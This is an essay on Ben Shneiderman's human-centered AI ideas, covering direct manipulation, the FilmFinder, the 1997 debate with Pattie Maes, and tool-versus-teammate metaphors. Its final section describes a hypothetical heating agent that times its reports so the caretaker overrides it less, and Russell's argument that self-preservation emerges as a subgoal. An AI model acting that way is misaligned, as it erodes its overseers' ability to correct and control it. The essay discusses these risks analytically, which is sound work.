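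### Direct manipulation and the FilmFinder

Shneiderman's own contribution to this tradition began with the screen. In 1982 he coined the term *direct manipulation* for interfaces in which users act on visible objects through quick, small, reversible steps. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper of 1997, reduced the idea to three rules:

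1. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay on display.
2. The user points, drags or presses labeled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
3. Each operation is fast, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect immediately.

The FilmFinder, a program he developed with Christopher Ahlberg, follows all three. It displays films as colored rectangles on a chart. The color shows the type of film, the horizontal position shows the year, and the vertical position shows its popularity in video-store rentals. Buttons next to the chart select types such as drama or mystery, and sliders set ranges such as length.

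Suppose someone wants a popular mystery that lasts less than two hours. She presses the button for mysteries, and the rectangles for all other films disappear. She drags the length slider down to 120 minutes, and the longer mysteries disappear too. If only three are left, she can raise the limit a little to bring some back. She never writes a query, and the number of rectangles on the screen shows her whether her criteria are too narrow.

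According to Shneiderman, people found information faster with the FilmFinder and a similar program for house hunting than with queries in ordinary language, and they understood and liked these programs. He gives no figures in the 1997 paper. The language programs of the early 1990s were also far weaker than a current chatbot, so the comparison would need repeating today. Sliders and buttons depend on data with fixed fields. The FilmFinder can handle "a mystery under two hours" but not "something my father would enjoy after a bad week", which a person can type into a chatbot.

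In the same paper, from the year he debated software agents with Pattie Maes of MIT, Shneiderman recommended direct manipulation instead of agents that guess what their users want. He doubted that a computer could work out intentions so easily, and complained that agent designers rarely provided ways to monitor an agent or discussed who was responsible when it failed. He thought that even occasional surprises make users stop to see what happened and worry about what will change next.

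As evidence that people avoid complex, unpredictable systems, Shneiderman mentioned pilots who switch off automatic piloting devices and owners of video recorders who doubt that they can program them. The video recorder is a poor example because it did exactly what its owner set it to do, and the trouble lay in the controls. If anything, it shows that a bad control panel can be as much of an obstacle as a bad agent, which is a reason to design panels carefully. Shneiderman did propose replacing agents with more elaborate control panels, modeled on cruise control and television remotes.

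### From sliders to supertools

Many of Shneiderman's Prometheus Principles restate the idea of direct manipulation at greater length. When a user drags a file to the trash can on a computer screen, for example, she sees it drop, hears it land and knows what has happened. In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman carries these rules over to AI because people are responsible for what they do with a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do.

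Shneiderman defined supertools in an exchange with Mica Endsley, who defended the idea of AI as a teammate. He recounts in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) that he told her supertools let people carry out tasks beyond what they can do by themselves. He argued that people and computers differ greatly, and that designers who think in terms of tools are more likely to use what computers are distinctively good at.

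This definition is looser than the rules for direct manipulation, because a product can meet it without being predictable. The FilmFinder applies a filter, so a user who sets the length to 120 minutes knows which films it will remove. A machine-learning system may give her a result she could not have foreseen and can't easily check. In the same 2023 piece, Shneiderman called ChatGPT impressive as a supertool but agreed that it needed stronger protection against fabrications and abusive language. He sided with those who wanted to pause its dissemination and continue its development. A program that invents facts falls well short of what he asked of interfaces in 1997, and its user can answer for the result only by checking it herself.

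### Four pairs of metaphors

Shneiderman's 2022 book presents the supertool alongside three related metaphors. These metaphors rest on a distinction between two goals of AI research, which Shneiderman summarizes on his page about the book. The first, which he calls AI science, is to build machines that can do what people do. The second, AI engineering, is to develop useful products that people want. He considers both valuable, but he thinks designers go wrong when they apply lessons from emulating people to products, because they then assume that a good product should resemble a person.

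Each pair in the book combines a metaphor from emulation with one from application. The examples in the table come from slides Shneiderman showed at a National Academy of Sciences workshop in 2021.

| Metaphor from emulating people | Metaphor for useful products | His examples of the useful product |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent, which works out what its user wants and acts on it | Supertool | Spelling correction, navigation programs, the Bloomberg Terminal for financial data |
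| Teammate, which shares a task with people | Tele-bot, which a person operates from a distance | NASA's Mars rovers, the da Vinci surgical system |
| Assured autonomy, in which designers establish beforehand that a system can safely run by itself | Control center, from which people supervise automated systems | Monitoring rooms in hospitals and for counterterrorism |
| Social robot, which looks or behaves like a companion | Active appliance, which does a household or medical job | Dishwashers, rice cookers, pacemakers |

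He prefers the metaphors in the middle column for most products, but he presents both sides of each pair as material for combined designs. One reason for his preference is that only people are legally and morally liable. In a passage on his slides, the manufacturer of the da Vinci system makes the same point, explaining that the surgeon performs the operation by guiding the instruments from a console. Another reason is that designers who copy people may neglect sensors, databases and displays that no person has.

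In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman applies the preference to the care of older people. Some AI developers might build a robot that clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher. Shneiderman would put a small dishwasher in or beside the table so that an older person could slide the plates in herself, because he thinks the robot erodes her sense of being able to manage. His argument is persuasive for someone who can lift a plate. For someone who can't, the robot might make it possible to eat at home without help, although Shneiderman would rather have the volunteer who delivers her meal clear the table and stay to talk.

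Choosing a metaphor from the middle column does not guarantee a high degree of human control. Shneiderman counts the pacemaker as an active appliance, yet he places it in the lower right of his chart, where automation is high and human control is low. The metaphors mainly discourage designers from imitating people, and a product that doesn't imitate people can still leave its user with few choices.

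### A control panel for a chatbot

In March 2026 Shneiderman returned to his 1997 proposal, this time for chatbots. *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026) describes his keynote to researchers who study information search, many of whom expected people to find information by conversing with AI agents. He proposed that a user should still begin with a request in ordinary language, but with a panel beside it showing goals, styles, tones and formats to choose from. She would then refine the request by rewriting it or by making selections on further panels customized to her needs. AI would set the defaults and recommend options.

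The principle is "recognition over recall", meaning people find it easier to pick an option they can see than to remember that it exists. Shneiderman says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. A student who wants to understand photosynthesis may never think to ask for a quiz or a comparison table, but she might choose one from a list. He believes the panel would lead users to take on more ambitious tasks. He also believes it would remove the suggestion of a humanlike agent, making it clearer that users are responsible for the results. He reports no trial of the design to test these predictions.

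How much control the panel gives depends on what its options change. Style, tone and format affect the answer. The choice of goal goes further, because learning a subject and summarizing it call for different work. But Shneiderman modeled the panel on the booking pages of airlines, hotels and restaurants, which offer much more control. An airline passenger chooses the date, destination and fare, which are the substance of the purchase. The equivalent for a chatbot would be choosing which sources it may use, how recent they must be and what it should do when they conflict. The further panels could include such choices, but the ones he names mostly concern the form of the answer.

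The FilmFinder also shows the films themselves, so a user can see what each move of the slider has removed, whereas a chatbot's panel shows the options but not the material behind the answer. If the student switches from a formal to a friendly tone, the program may write a new answer with different content, and she would have to compare the two versions to find out. She can easily switch back, but she learns little about how the program reached either answer.

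This may not matter much for a single answer, since she can read it and ask again. It matters more when the system does a long piece of work before she sees anything. After the talk, the search researcher Ryen White, who has argued that agents will spare people the effort of dividing large tasks into smaller ones, wrote to Shneiderman that control was especially interesting now that AI was beginning to handle long-running, complex tasks. For those tasks, a user would want to limit what the system may do and see its progress, and choosing its tone doesn't let her do either.

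Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, objected to the idea that AI is just a tool. He told Shneiderman that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. Shah preferred the word "supertool." He suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. That would be a fair test of the panel, and stricter than asking whether users feel in control.

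### How far the descent holds

Tong calls human-centered AI the full maturation of Engelbart's framework. Both want a powerful computer that serves a person's own understanding and purposes. But Engelbart thought the computer was only part of the job. He expected the quickest gains to come from giving each person a computer with a display while also developing new methods of thinking and working that would make use of it. He allowed that some research projects might consider changes that required years of special training, or even special drugs.

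Later in his report, Engelbart illustrates this with a fictional expert named Joe, who types by pressing several keys at once with either hand. With a private set of abbreviations, Joe reaches about 180 words a minute, and a visitor can barely follow what he is doing.

Shneiderman's first claim for direct manipulation, that novices can learn the basics quickly, usually by watching someone more experienced, is nearly the reverse of Engelbart's view. He also says that users are often content to stay at the first level of a complex system, and he sees no harm in that. Engelbart would probably have thought it a waste, because he believed the largest gains came when people reorganized their work around a new tool and then used their improved methods to invent better tools.

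The contrast has limits, because direct manipulation is also meant to let experts work fast and define new functions, and in 2026 Shneiderman hoped his panel would turn experts into "SuperExperts". He also asks a great deal of the organizations behind a product, and Engelbart came to see organizations as part of augmentation. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes Engelbart as saying that tools, methods and organizational structures form "one big system that augments human capability". But Shneiderman's organizational measures are meant to make products safe, while Engelbart wanted organizations to change so that their members could solve harder problems.

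This difference hardly matters for a thermostat, where a good display is enough, but it matters a lot for a chatbot. A panel can remind a lawyer that she may ask for a summary with quotations, but it can't teach her to look up the cases before she files the document. An engineer who followed Engelbart would treat the checking routine and training in it as part of the design. Shneiderman is right that the user is responsible for the result, but his statement leaves her to work out the routine herself.

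Supporters of AI agents could also claim Engelbart as a forerunner, based on one passage. He distinguished the work that contributes directly to a task from the "executive" work of planning, scheduling and supervising it. He called the executive work a necessary burden and thought that a computer that only made it more effective would bring significant gains. White's hope that agents will divide up tasks for people sounds similar. But Engelbart went on to describe a person who plans with the help of flexible displays and keeps revising the plan as her understanding grows. An agent that makes the plan out of her sight would relieve her of the burden but also deprive her of that understanding.

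### An old quarrel

Since the time of Engelbart and Licklider, researchers who want machines to match human abilities have argued with those who want machines to extend them. Shneiderman thinks the argument is no longer worth having. He builds on AI methods, calls both research goals valuable, and wrote an opinion piece for *Scientific American* on why AI needs pragmatists as well as visionaries. When the journalist John Markoff portrayed him in 2020 as a critic of AI, he told the University of Maryland that he was really an advocate of human-computer interaction who preferred to "take positive positions".

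Shneiderman tries to avoid a dispute with AI enthusiasts by accepting their aims in research, but he wants the products people use to remain tools. In the 2021 essay he grants that both views of AI design have value, and in the same sentence he calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy. In 2026 he was still objecting to the word "agent", which he told Shah had raised computers to the level of people and caused many misconceptions. Licklider had also wanted to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, and did so by conceding the distant future to them.

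## The case for agents and teammates instead of tools

Shneiderman was already objecting to the word "agent" in 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes, director of the software agents group at the MIT Media Laboratory. They debated in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes wanted software that acts for its users, while Shneiderman wanted software that users operate themselves. Other researchers have gone further than Maes and argued that some machines should work with people as teammates.

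### Delegating to software

Maes described a software agent as a program that learns its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as those interests change. Her group had built several, including Letizia, which looked ahead through the links on the web page its user was reading. It might point a scuba diver browsing an entertainment site to pages on diving in Florida. Another project, Kasbah, was a marketplace where agents bought and sold for their owners. A student selling a U2 album could tell her agent to ask $12, go no lower than $9, and wait most of two months before dropping the price. The group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was setting it up for 15,000 at MIT.

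Maes thought people would need software agents because computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited amount of information, and its one user had filed all of it. The Web changed constantly and had no overall structure, so no designer could lay it out on a screen the way the FilmFinder laid out films. Computer users were increasingly consumers who couldn't program their video recorders. They also had more and more to keep track of, and Maes argued that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate, as professors delegate work to students.

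Shneiderman wanted to handle the growth of information with better displays that showed thousands of items on a screen instead of 40 icons, because people notice patterns that nobody thought to look for. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted how long each had waited for a decision on a treatment plan. Some of the points formed lines, which his team first took for a bug. Each line represented young people whom the authorities had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for drug possession, and whose plans they had settled together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people would notice.

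That chart relied on orderly records, and Maes replied that they were working on different problems, since he studied professionals with well-organized data and she studied people who might use the Web for a couple of hours a week. Later developments support her on this point, since most people now find things on the Web through search engines and recommendations, not through a map of its contents.

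Better displays also don't help someone who would rather not do the task at all. Maes said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. She would take the car to a mechanic and give up control over the details, as long as the work was satisfactory and saved her time. She accepted that she would never learn about cars this way, because she wanted to learn about other things.

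Shneiderman replied that users want to feel "they did the job", not "some magical agent". The direct-manipulation side made the same claim in the press release that CHI 97 (1997) issued before the second debate, saying that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. This is true of only some tasks. A photographer may take pride in editing her pictures, but few people take pride in filing an expense claim.

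Shneiderman had a better reply on responsibility. He complained that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents made the computer sound responsible for failures that its programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why this was a special problem for agents. Her own analogy of a mechanic shows why it might be. A car owner can sue a mechanic who ruins the engine, but the owner of an agent can't sue the program, and so is still responsible for the work it does. With Kasbah, that was tolerable because the seller set the lowest price herself and could lose little. It would be harder to accept if the agent chose its own limits.

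An audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, where users' mistakes can be deadly. Maes said she worked on applications where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her argument for delegation, at least in 1997, therefore applied mainly to low-stakes tasks. Shneiderman said that operators who can't predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped them.

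### How far the two sides converged

Shneiderman joked that there were two Pattie Maeses, an earlier one who wanted agents to appear "as living entities on the screen" and a new one who put users' understanding and control first. Maes answered that he was quoting her group's work on animated characters, which had nothing to do with software agents, and that the most successful agents were nearly invisible. She also said that agents complemented direct manipulation and could not replace it. Users would still need to look up films themselves, she said, and must be able to bypass the agent. She imagined a version of the FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted the part of the chart the user would probably like.

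Shneiderman conceded "half a point" in return. Software could adapt freely "below the table", provided that the part users saw stayed predictable, as a car's gas pedal does. Firefly, a recommendation site that Maes had co-founded, already worked this way. Its users made choices by clicking. Shneiderman pointed out that the site's description of the system did not use the word "agents".

Another questioner thought this put Shneiderman on a slippery slope, arguing that a designer who lets a system do anything unexpected has taken a step towards agents. Shneiderman replied that he favored more automation if it made users more productive and preserved their sense of control and responsibility, and he admitted that he was "sort of not answering". His reply foreshadows the two-dimensional framework he proposed 23 years later, but it doesn't settle how unpredictable a program can become before the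 user is no longer operating it.

His predictions about technology were mixed. He was right that cute onscreen characters, such as those in Microsoft's Bob, had failed. But he said that interaction in ordinary language had not succeeded either, and that people would not generally control computers by speech. The evidence in 1997 supported him, since the commercial programs that answered typed questions about databases had disappeared. By 2026, however, he was proposing a control panel for ChatGPT in which the user starts by typing a request in ordinary language.

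### The autofocus camera

During the CHI debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a kind of agent. It made a decision on his behalf, although it didn't meet her definition because it neither learned his interests nor ran without him. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the debate with that camera, and most of his pictures turned out blurred. He didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame, so he pointed it at the stage in general and it focused on the poster behind the speakers.

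Shneiderman added the story to the published debate to support his side. He wrote that agents don't always do what people expect and that using them well takes some knowledge. He accepted part of the blame for not instructing Wexelblat. He thought Wexelblat might share it as the direct user, and the manufacturer might share it for a design that gave too little feedback.

By 2020 Shneiderman was using the camera as his main example of high automation with high human control. Phone manufacturers had solved Wexelblat's problem with better feedback and more automation. Photographers were glad to let the camera focus, as Maes would expect, and they got good pictures once they could see what it was doing, as Shneiderman would expect.

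A photograph is unusually easy to check, though. The diver who relies on Letizia sees the pages it suggests but not the ones it passed over, and she could find those only by doing the search herself. An agent is most useful when its user can't look at everything, and in those cases even a good display can show her only part of what it did.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a middle way in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. His example, LookOut, worked with an email and calendar program. It used the message on the screen to estimate how likely the user was to want a meeting in her calendar. Then it drafted an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing, choosing the action with the highest expected value.

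Suppose the values, in seconds of the user's time, are as follows.

| | She wants the appointment | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The program creates it | Saves 30 | Costs 30 |
| The program asks first | Saves 20 | Costs 5 |
| The program does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants the appointment, creating it saves her an average of 30*p* − 30(1 − *p*) seconds, or 60*p* − 30. Asking first saves her an average of 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) seconds, or 25*p* − 5. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 20 percent, and creating the appointment without asking is better than asking when *p* is above about 71 percent. At 40 percent, creating it would waste 6 seconds of her time on average and asking would save her 5, so the program should ask.

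The thresholds depend on the stakes. If creating the appointment also sent an acceptance to someone else, and undoing the mistake took five minutes, the program should act without asking only when *p* was above about 97 percent. The estimate of *p* must also be accurate. If the program puts it at 90 percent when the true figure is 60, it will act and save her 6 seconds on average, whereas asking would have saved her 10.

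Such a program moves between levels on the ten-level scale from one message to the next. It takes no action on one, asks for approval before handling another (level 5), and handles a third by itself (level 7). This conflicts with Shneiderman's demand for predictability, because the user can't be sure which to expect. A designer could partly address the problem by letting the user set the thresholds, for example with a rule that the program never sends anything without asking. The user would then control the policy and leave individual decisions to the program, as the owner of a thermostat does.

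*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a recent article in Communications of the ACM, takes a similar approach. It recommends that systems estimate their own confidence accurately and use it to decide what to put forward. It also recommends that users choose how closely to oversee the work, with less oversight where the stakes are low and people understand the system well. The co-pilot works under a human pilot who makes the critical decisions and bears the responsibility, which Shneiderman would accept. But the article also allows an AI co-pilot "some degree of agency and intrinsic motivation", whereas Shneiderman told Chirag Shah in 2026 that only people have intentions.

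### Machines as teammates

Maes's agents worked for their users while the users did something else. But when a person works alongside a robot or an automated system, each has to keep track of what the other is doing. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues based their approach to design on this interdependence. In their view, designers have to work out where the person and the machine depend on each other and support them at those points, as well as dividing up the tasks and making the machine better at its share.

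Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a long table through a doorway. The robot is self-sufficient because it can lift its end unaided. But it also has to signal before it stops, notice when its partner starts to turn, and back up when she tells it to, and a stronger motor wouldn't help with any of this. Bradshaw had listed such requirements in 2004 with the psychologist Gary Klein and others, in a paper on making automation a "team player". Members of a team agree to work together, can predict and direct each other, and maintain a shared understanding of what is going on.

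Shneiderman's principles already call for a machine that users can predict and direct. A teammate, unlike a tool, must also anticipate its partner. Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, works on this ability and favors treating people and AI as teammates. She says that a cognitive model may at first predict a person's choices little better than chance, but that it learns from the individual as it observes more decisions. Such a model requires people to reveal more about themselves. Yenta, one of Maes's agents, read its user's email and files to find people with similar interests, whereas someone using the FilmFinder reveals only where she has set the sliders.

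Shneiderman generally replies that human relationships are a poor model for machines because people and computers are so different. *Tools or Teammates* (2023), a discussion on a forum for human-factors specialists, opens with a post reporting that some researchers reject machine teammates for lacking robust mental models and having little self-awareness. Others defend the idea by pointing to search-and-rescue teams, in which people work with dogs. A dog doesn't share its handler's understanding of the mission, but it has skills the handler lacks and can learn to work with her. The comparison shows that a teammate need not resemble a person, but not that a program has the qualities that make a dog a good partner. The handler also remains responsible for what the dog does.

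People who build AI systems disagree too. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kartik Talamadupula, who heads AI at a company selling software for mixed human and AI workforces, says a true team member needs more autonomy, but that people can't yet fully trust language models and real teaming is still far off. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks calling AI a "partner" is a mistake because it treats AI as human. He calls AI a powerful tool whose input people should weigh carefully, and says they can trust it too much, as in criminal sentencing, or too little, as when doctors discount its decisions.

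The same article reports an MIT finding that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This counts against assuming that teaming brings gains by itself. The finding also applies to tools, since a person using an AI tool is such a combination.

### Endsley's concession

Mica Endsley, who has spent decades studying how operators lose track of automated systems, defends the idea of AI as a teammate. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), she argues that people need to stay aware of what an AI system is doing to work with it and oversee it, and she proposes transparency and explanation as ways to keep them aware. A system that kept its operator informed would address the problem she had called the automation conundrum.

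When she and Shneiderman debated the two metaphors by email, he argued for the supertool, and she conceded more than he did. Shneiderman quotes her as writing that he had "made a good case" against considering people and AI teammates. She agreed that, with the technology of the day, AI "fails to deliver" any of the qualities of a teammate. She then asked whether teaming with AI would be possible or desirable in the future, and what capabilities it would require.

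Endsley treats the AI teammate as a research goal, while Shneiderman thinks it is the wrong goal even if researchers could reach it. New technology could settle whether such teammates are possible, but not his objection, which is about who is responsible. Endsley wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and today's chatbots can explain themselves and take instructions in conversation, which removes one obvious shortcoming of earlier systems. But Etzioni warns that their explanations may not reflect how they reached an answer, and an operator who relied on a false explanation would be worse off than one who had none.

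Specialists were still divided in June 2025, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like*. The title presents the question as a matter of degree and a choice for designers. A system could then, for example, be more like a teammate in reporting its progress without being asked and more like a tool in never acting without a command.

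Others think having to choose between tool and teammate is unhelpful. In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, Bruni and colleagues propose a different metaphor, the sidekick from popular fiction, who does some of the work and also makes the hero's work easier. They applied it to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defense, and report that it led to design ideas they would not otherwise have had. A good metaphor can help designers find ideas without describing the machine accurately.

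### What "just a tool" leaves out

Chirag Shah disagrees with Shneiderman but also rejects the idea of AI as a teammate. In December 2025, he and Lynda Tamine argued that "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when people look for information with AI, and hides questions of agency, accountability and labor. Shah accepts that AI is by nature a tool, but in the 2026 exchange that Shneiderman published, he objected that "just a tool" understates its practical effects. He thinks AI systems change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for an idea and who answers for it.

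Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that supports part of this. Participants learned about a topic using either Google or an AI system, then wrote advice for a friend without technology. The AI group spent less time learning, learned less, and felt less ownership of what they knew. Their advice was shorter, less distinctive and rated less helpful. The researchers attributed these differences to the Google users having to open links and summarize across sources, while the AI did that for the other group.

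If that explanation is right, removing the suggestion of a humanlike agent would not solve the problem. A search tool with a plain control panel could produce the same summary, and its user would skip the same work. Shah wants designers to treat AI as a scaffold that helps people learn instead of sparing them the effort. Shneiderman agrees that learning should be a result of search, but a supertool can give its user full control over the answer and still leave her knowing less about the subject. That may be fine for someone who only needs the answer, as Maes said about her car.

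Shneiderman's view that users remain responsible faces a further difficulty. He pointed his readers to a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI responses made people surer they were in the right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. He was particularly interested in their reduced willingness to accept responsibility. If a product weakens users' sense of responsibility, calling it a tool won't restore it, even though the law can still hold them responsible. The designer would have to change how the product responds.

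### What the metaphor changes in a design

The metaphor affects how a product looks and talks, and here the evidence leans towards Shneiderman. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), researchers asked people who had written with an AI agent whether it should be more humanlike. The participants generally meant to use it as a tool and saw no need for a tool to seem human, and one found its attempts to imitate a person "a little bit unsettling". The participants had done only one kind of task, though, and their views on humanlikeness outside writing were more varied.

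Calling a system a teammate can also put people off before they have used it. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool* (2026), psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson says employees may resist the label or feel devalued by their organization. She adds that her recent work suggests the label may make people less willing to work with AI agents. *What's in a Name* (2026), a study of how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect acceptance, observes that use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence on its effects. None of this counts against machines that share information and anticipate their partners, because a company could keep that design and drop the label.

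*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes plant operators who bring the output of a system that predicts breakdowns to a team meeting. The paper suggests that if the system were designed as a teammate, it would join the meeting, justify its warning, propose solutions and discuss the options. The staff would then have to negotiate which powers to give it, such as setting the repair date or choosing the repair team. They would oversee it through critical discussion with it.

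A designer who followed Shneiderman would probably build a display instead. It would show the sensor readings behind the warning and let staff compare the effects of different repair dates before choosing one. This is safer if the system is fluent but sometimes wrong. *AI as Teammate or Tool* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI in decision support and found a "fluency trap" that often raises trust without improving people's decisions. Staff may find it harder to doubt a warning that comes with a confident, well-phrased defense than one that comes with a graph.

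A teammate has an advantage over a tool when the people it works with are making the mistake. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites the 1977 Tenerife airport disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation, which happened partly because the junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain. A machine that waits for commands, like a silent co-pilot, won't question a bad decision. An interlock can block an action its designers foresaw, such as an overdose from Shneiderman's pain-relief device, but it can't ask staff why they want to postpone a repair for the third time.

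Calling a system a tool or a teammate doesn't determine how much it may do without approval. The factory could let a plain display book routine repairs automatically, or forbid a talkative teammate to book anything. Either way, its managers would have to set the limits, and they would need to know for which repairs mistakes would do little harm.

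## The objection from AI systems that pursue goals of their own

A manager who forbids a system to book expensive repairs controls it only if the system obeys the limit. Dishwashers and cameras may break, but they don't work to get around their controls. Some AI researchers expect more capable systems to do so, and their argument is a problem for Shneiderman's framework.

The objection concerns the vertical axis of Shneiderman's chart, which measures human control. He treats control as something that designers and organizations give people through settings, displays, overrides and staff who monitor the product. A product with better controls sits higher on the axis. That works as long as the machine does nothing to weaken those controls. A *goal-directed system*, one whose behavior is best predicted by the outcome it works towards, may weaken them.

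Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to reduce a building's heating bill and gives the caretaker a button to override it. Each time she presses the button, the bill goes up. The agent can lower the bill by running the boiler more efficiently, or by sending the temperature report after she has gone home, so that she presses the button less often. If the company measures success only by the bill, the agent's task doesn't penalize the second method. The button and display stay the same, but the caretaker has less control. Two products with identical panels could therefore belong at different levels of human control on the chart, depending on the goals their software pursues.

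The objection is that a camera combines high automation with high human control partly because it isn't working towards anything its user did not choose, and that an interface alone cannot guarantee this.

### Who makes the objection

Few of Shneiderman's critics have made this point against him by name. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest. It quotes his view that people must be able to anticipate what machines do because people are responsible for the outcome, then remarks that this vision "clashes with an opposite request" for increasingly autonomous AI. The remark is one sentence in a review of related work and doesn't argue that autonomous systems would defeat their users' controls.

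In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Gloria Andrada makes three other criticisms of his 2022 book. She doubts that doing more with a machine always extends a person's abilities, and points to evidence that GPS can make people worse at navigating. She thinks the book neglects the environmental harm AI causes. She also questions its assumption that every culture values self-efficacy and autonomy in the same way. All three criticisms would apply even to a machine that did exactly what its user wanted.

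The objection therefore has to come from general work on goal-directed AI, especially by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Some writers on human-centered design explicitly assume that people set a system's goals, which this work disputes. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, require people to set a system's central aims, such as accuracy in medical diagnosis, and do not want aims "emerging independently through algorithms". The rule is sensible, but it doesn't help an engineer find out whether a trained system complies.

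Jakob Nielsen, a usability expert, treats the assumption as a fact. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) expects superintelligent AI around 2030 and thinks people will stay in charge of it. He argues that evolution gave animals the drive to dominate and reproduce, but AI has no such drives because people designed it. "AI has no desires, so it will do what it is told," he writes. The main point in dispute is whether an AI without desires would necessarily do what it is told.

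### Shneiderman's reply

Shneiderman gave his most direct answer in his March 2026 exchange with Chirag Shah, where he wrote that people have "agency, goals, intentions, desires, and abilities", while any computing machine is just a tool or a supertool. On this view, the idea of an AI system with goals of its own is confused, and if a program does something its user did not want, someone designed it badly, tested it badly or misused it.

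He has long objected to the vocabulary that suggests otherwise. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, his exchange with the researcher Michael Muller, he reserves words such as "think", "know" and "intelligence" for people, a rule he has followed through six editions of his textbook. He doesn't want machines to call themselves "I" either. When ChatGPT apologized to him in 2023 for being unable to help with a request, he suggested it should instead have stated that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. In a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, excerpted by FlowingData, he calls the desire to build machines that seem human a "zombie idea".

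Shneiderman cares about this vocabulary because he thinks it affects who takes the blame. The NZ Herald reports his argument that designers of autonomous cars and weapons risk absolving people of ethical responsibility for what those systems do. He told Muller that intelligence might be a continuum but that responsibility is "more binary", so a more capable tool does not take over a share of the responsibility.

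Muller agreed that language models have no goals or intentions, but he was interested in cases in between, such as a sheepdog, whose goals sometimes match its handler's and sometimes don't. Like the handler of a rescue dog, the shepherd remains responsible even though the dog has goals of its own. Whether something has its own goals is therefore a separate question from who is responsible for it, although Shneiderman usually answers the two together.

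Shneiderman's complaint about the word "agent" has a similar limit. In ordinary English, an agent acts for someone else, as a travel agent does. Ryen White and Shah use a related sense for software, calling an agent an autonomous entity or program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the word more broadly, for anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat, and explains in a footnote that this sense does not imply acting for another. Shneiderman has a fair case that advertisers exploit the ordinary meaning to make software sound like a butler. But the objection uses only the broad sense, and it would still apply if everyone stopped using the word.

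### Pausing AI and the risk of extinction

In 2023 Shneiderman favored a pause in disseminating ChatGPT but not in developing it. The best-known proposal of that spring, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, instead called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause in dissemination makes sense if the danger comes from releasing an unfinished product to the public, but it helps less if a system can do damage while its developers are still testing it.

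Shneiderman is optimistic and brief about out-of-control AI. The University of Maryland's page about his book says a human-centered approach "will reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies", in a sentence that also covers robot-driven unemployment and threats to privacy. In a 2023 review of his first hundred weekly notes on human-centered AI, he listed machine autonomy, bias, human responsibility and social connection among their recurring subjects, but not human extinction.

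Shneiderman said that writing the notes had taught him to seek safer systems, because it was unrealistic to promise fully safe ones. Most branches of engineering work this way and learn from accidents. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction object that nobody would be left to learn from such an accident. This may worry Shneiderman less because he believes autonomous machines cannot exceed or replace human intelligence in any meaningful sense. Shneiderman (2021) describes the present as a decisive moment, but the dangers he names there are hidden bias in decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole, and targeted advertising based on people's private data.

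### Whether the objection needs intentions

Russell's argument concerns what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on his book *Human Compatible*, considers the common reply that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. He thinks a superintelligent machine would prevent this, "not because it 'wants to stay alive'" but because it couldn't achieve its objective once it was off.

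A chess program works in a similar way on a small scale. It protects its queen because positions with a queen usually lead to more wins, not because it fears losing the piece or was programmed with that aim. A player who said that the program was trying to keep its queen would predict its moves well, whatever she believed about its inner life. Russell argues that self-preservation and acquiring resources would likewise emerge as subgoals of almost any objective people might set.

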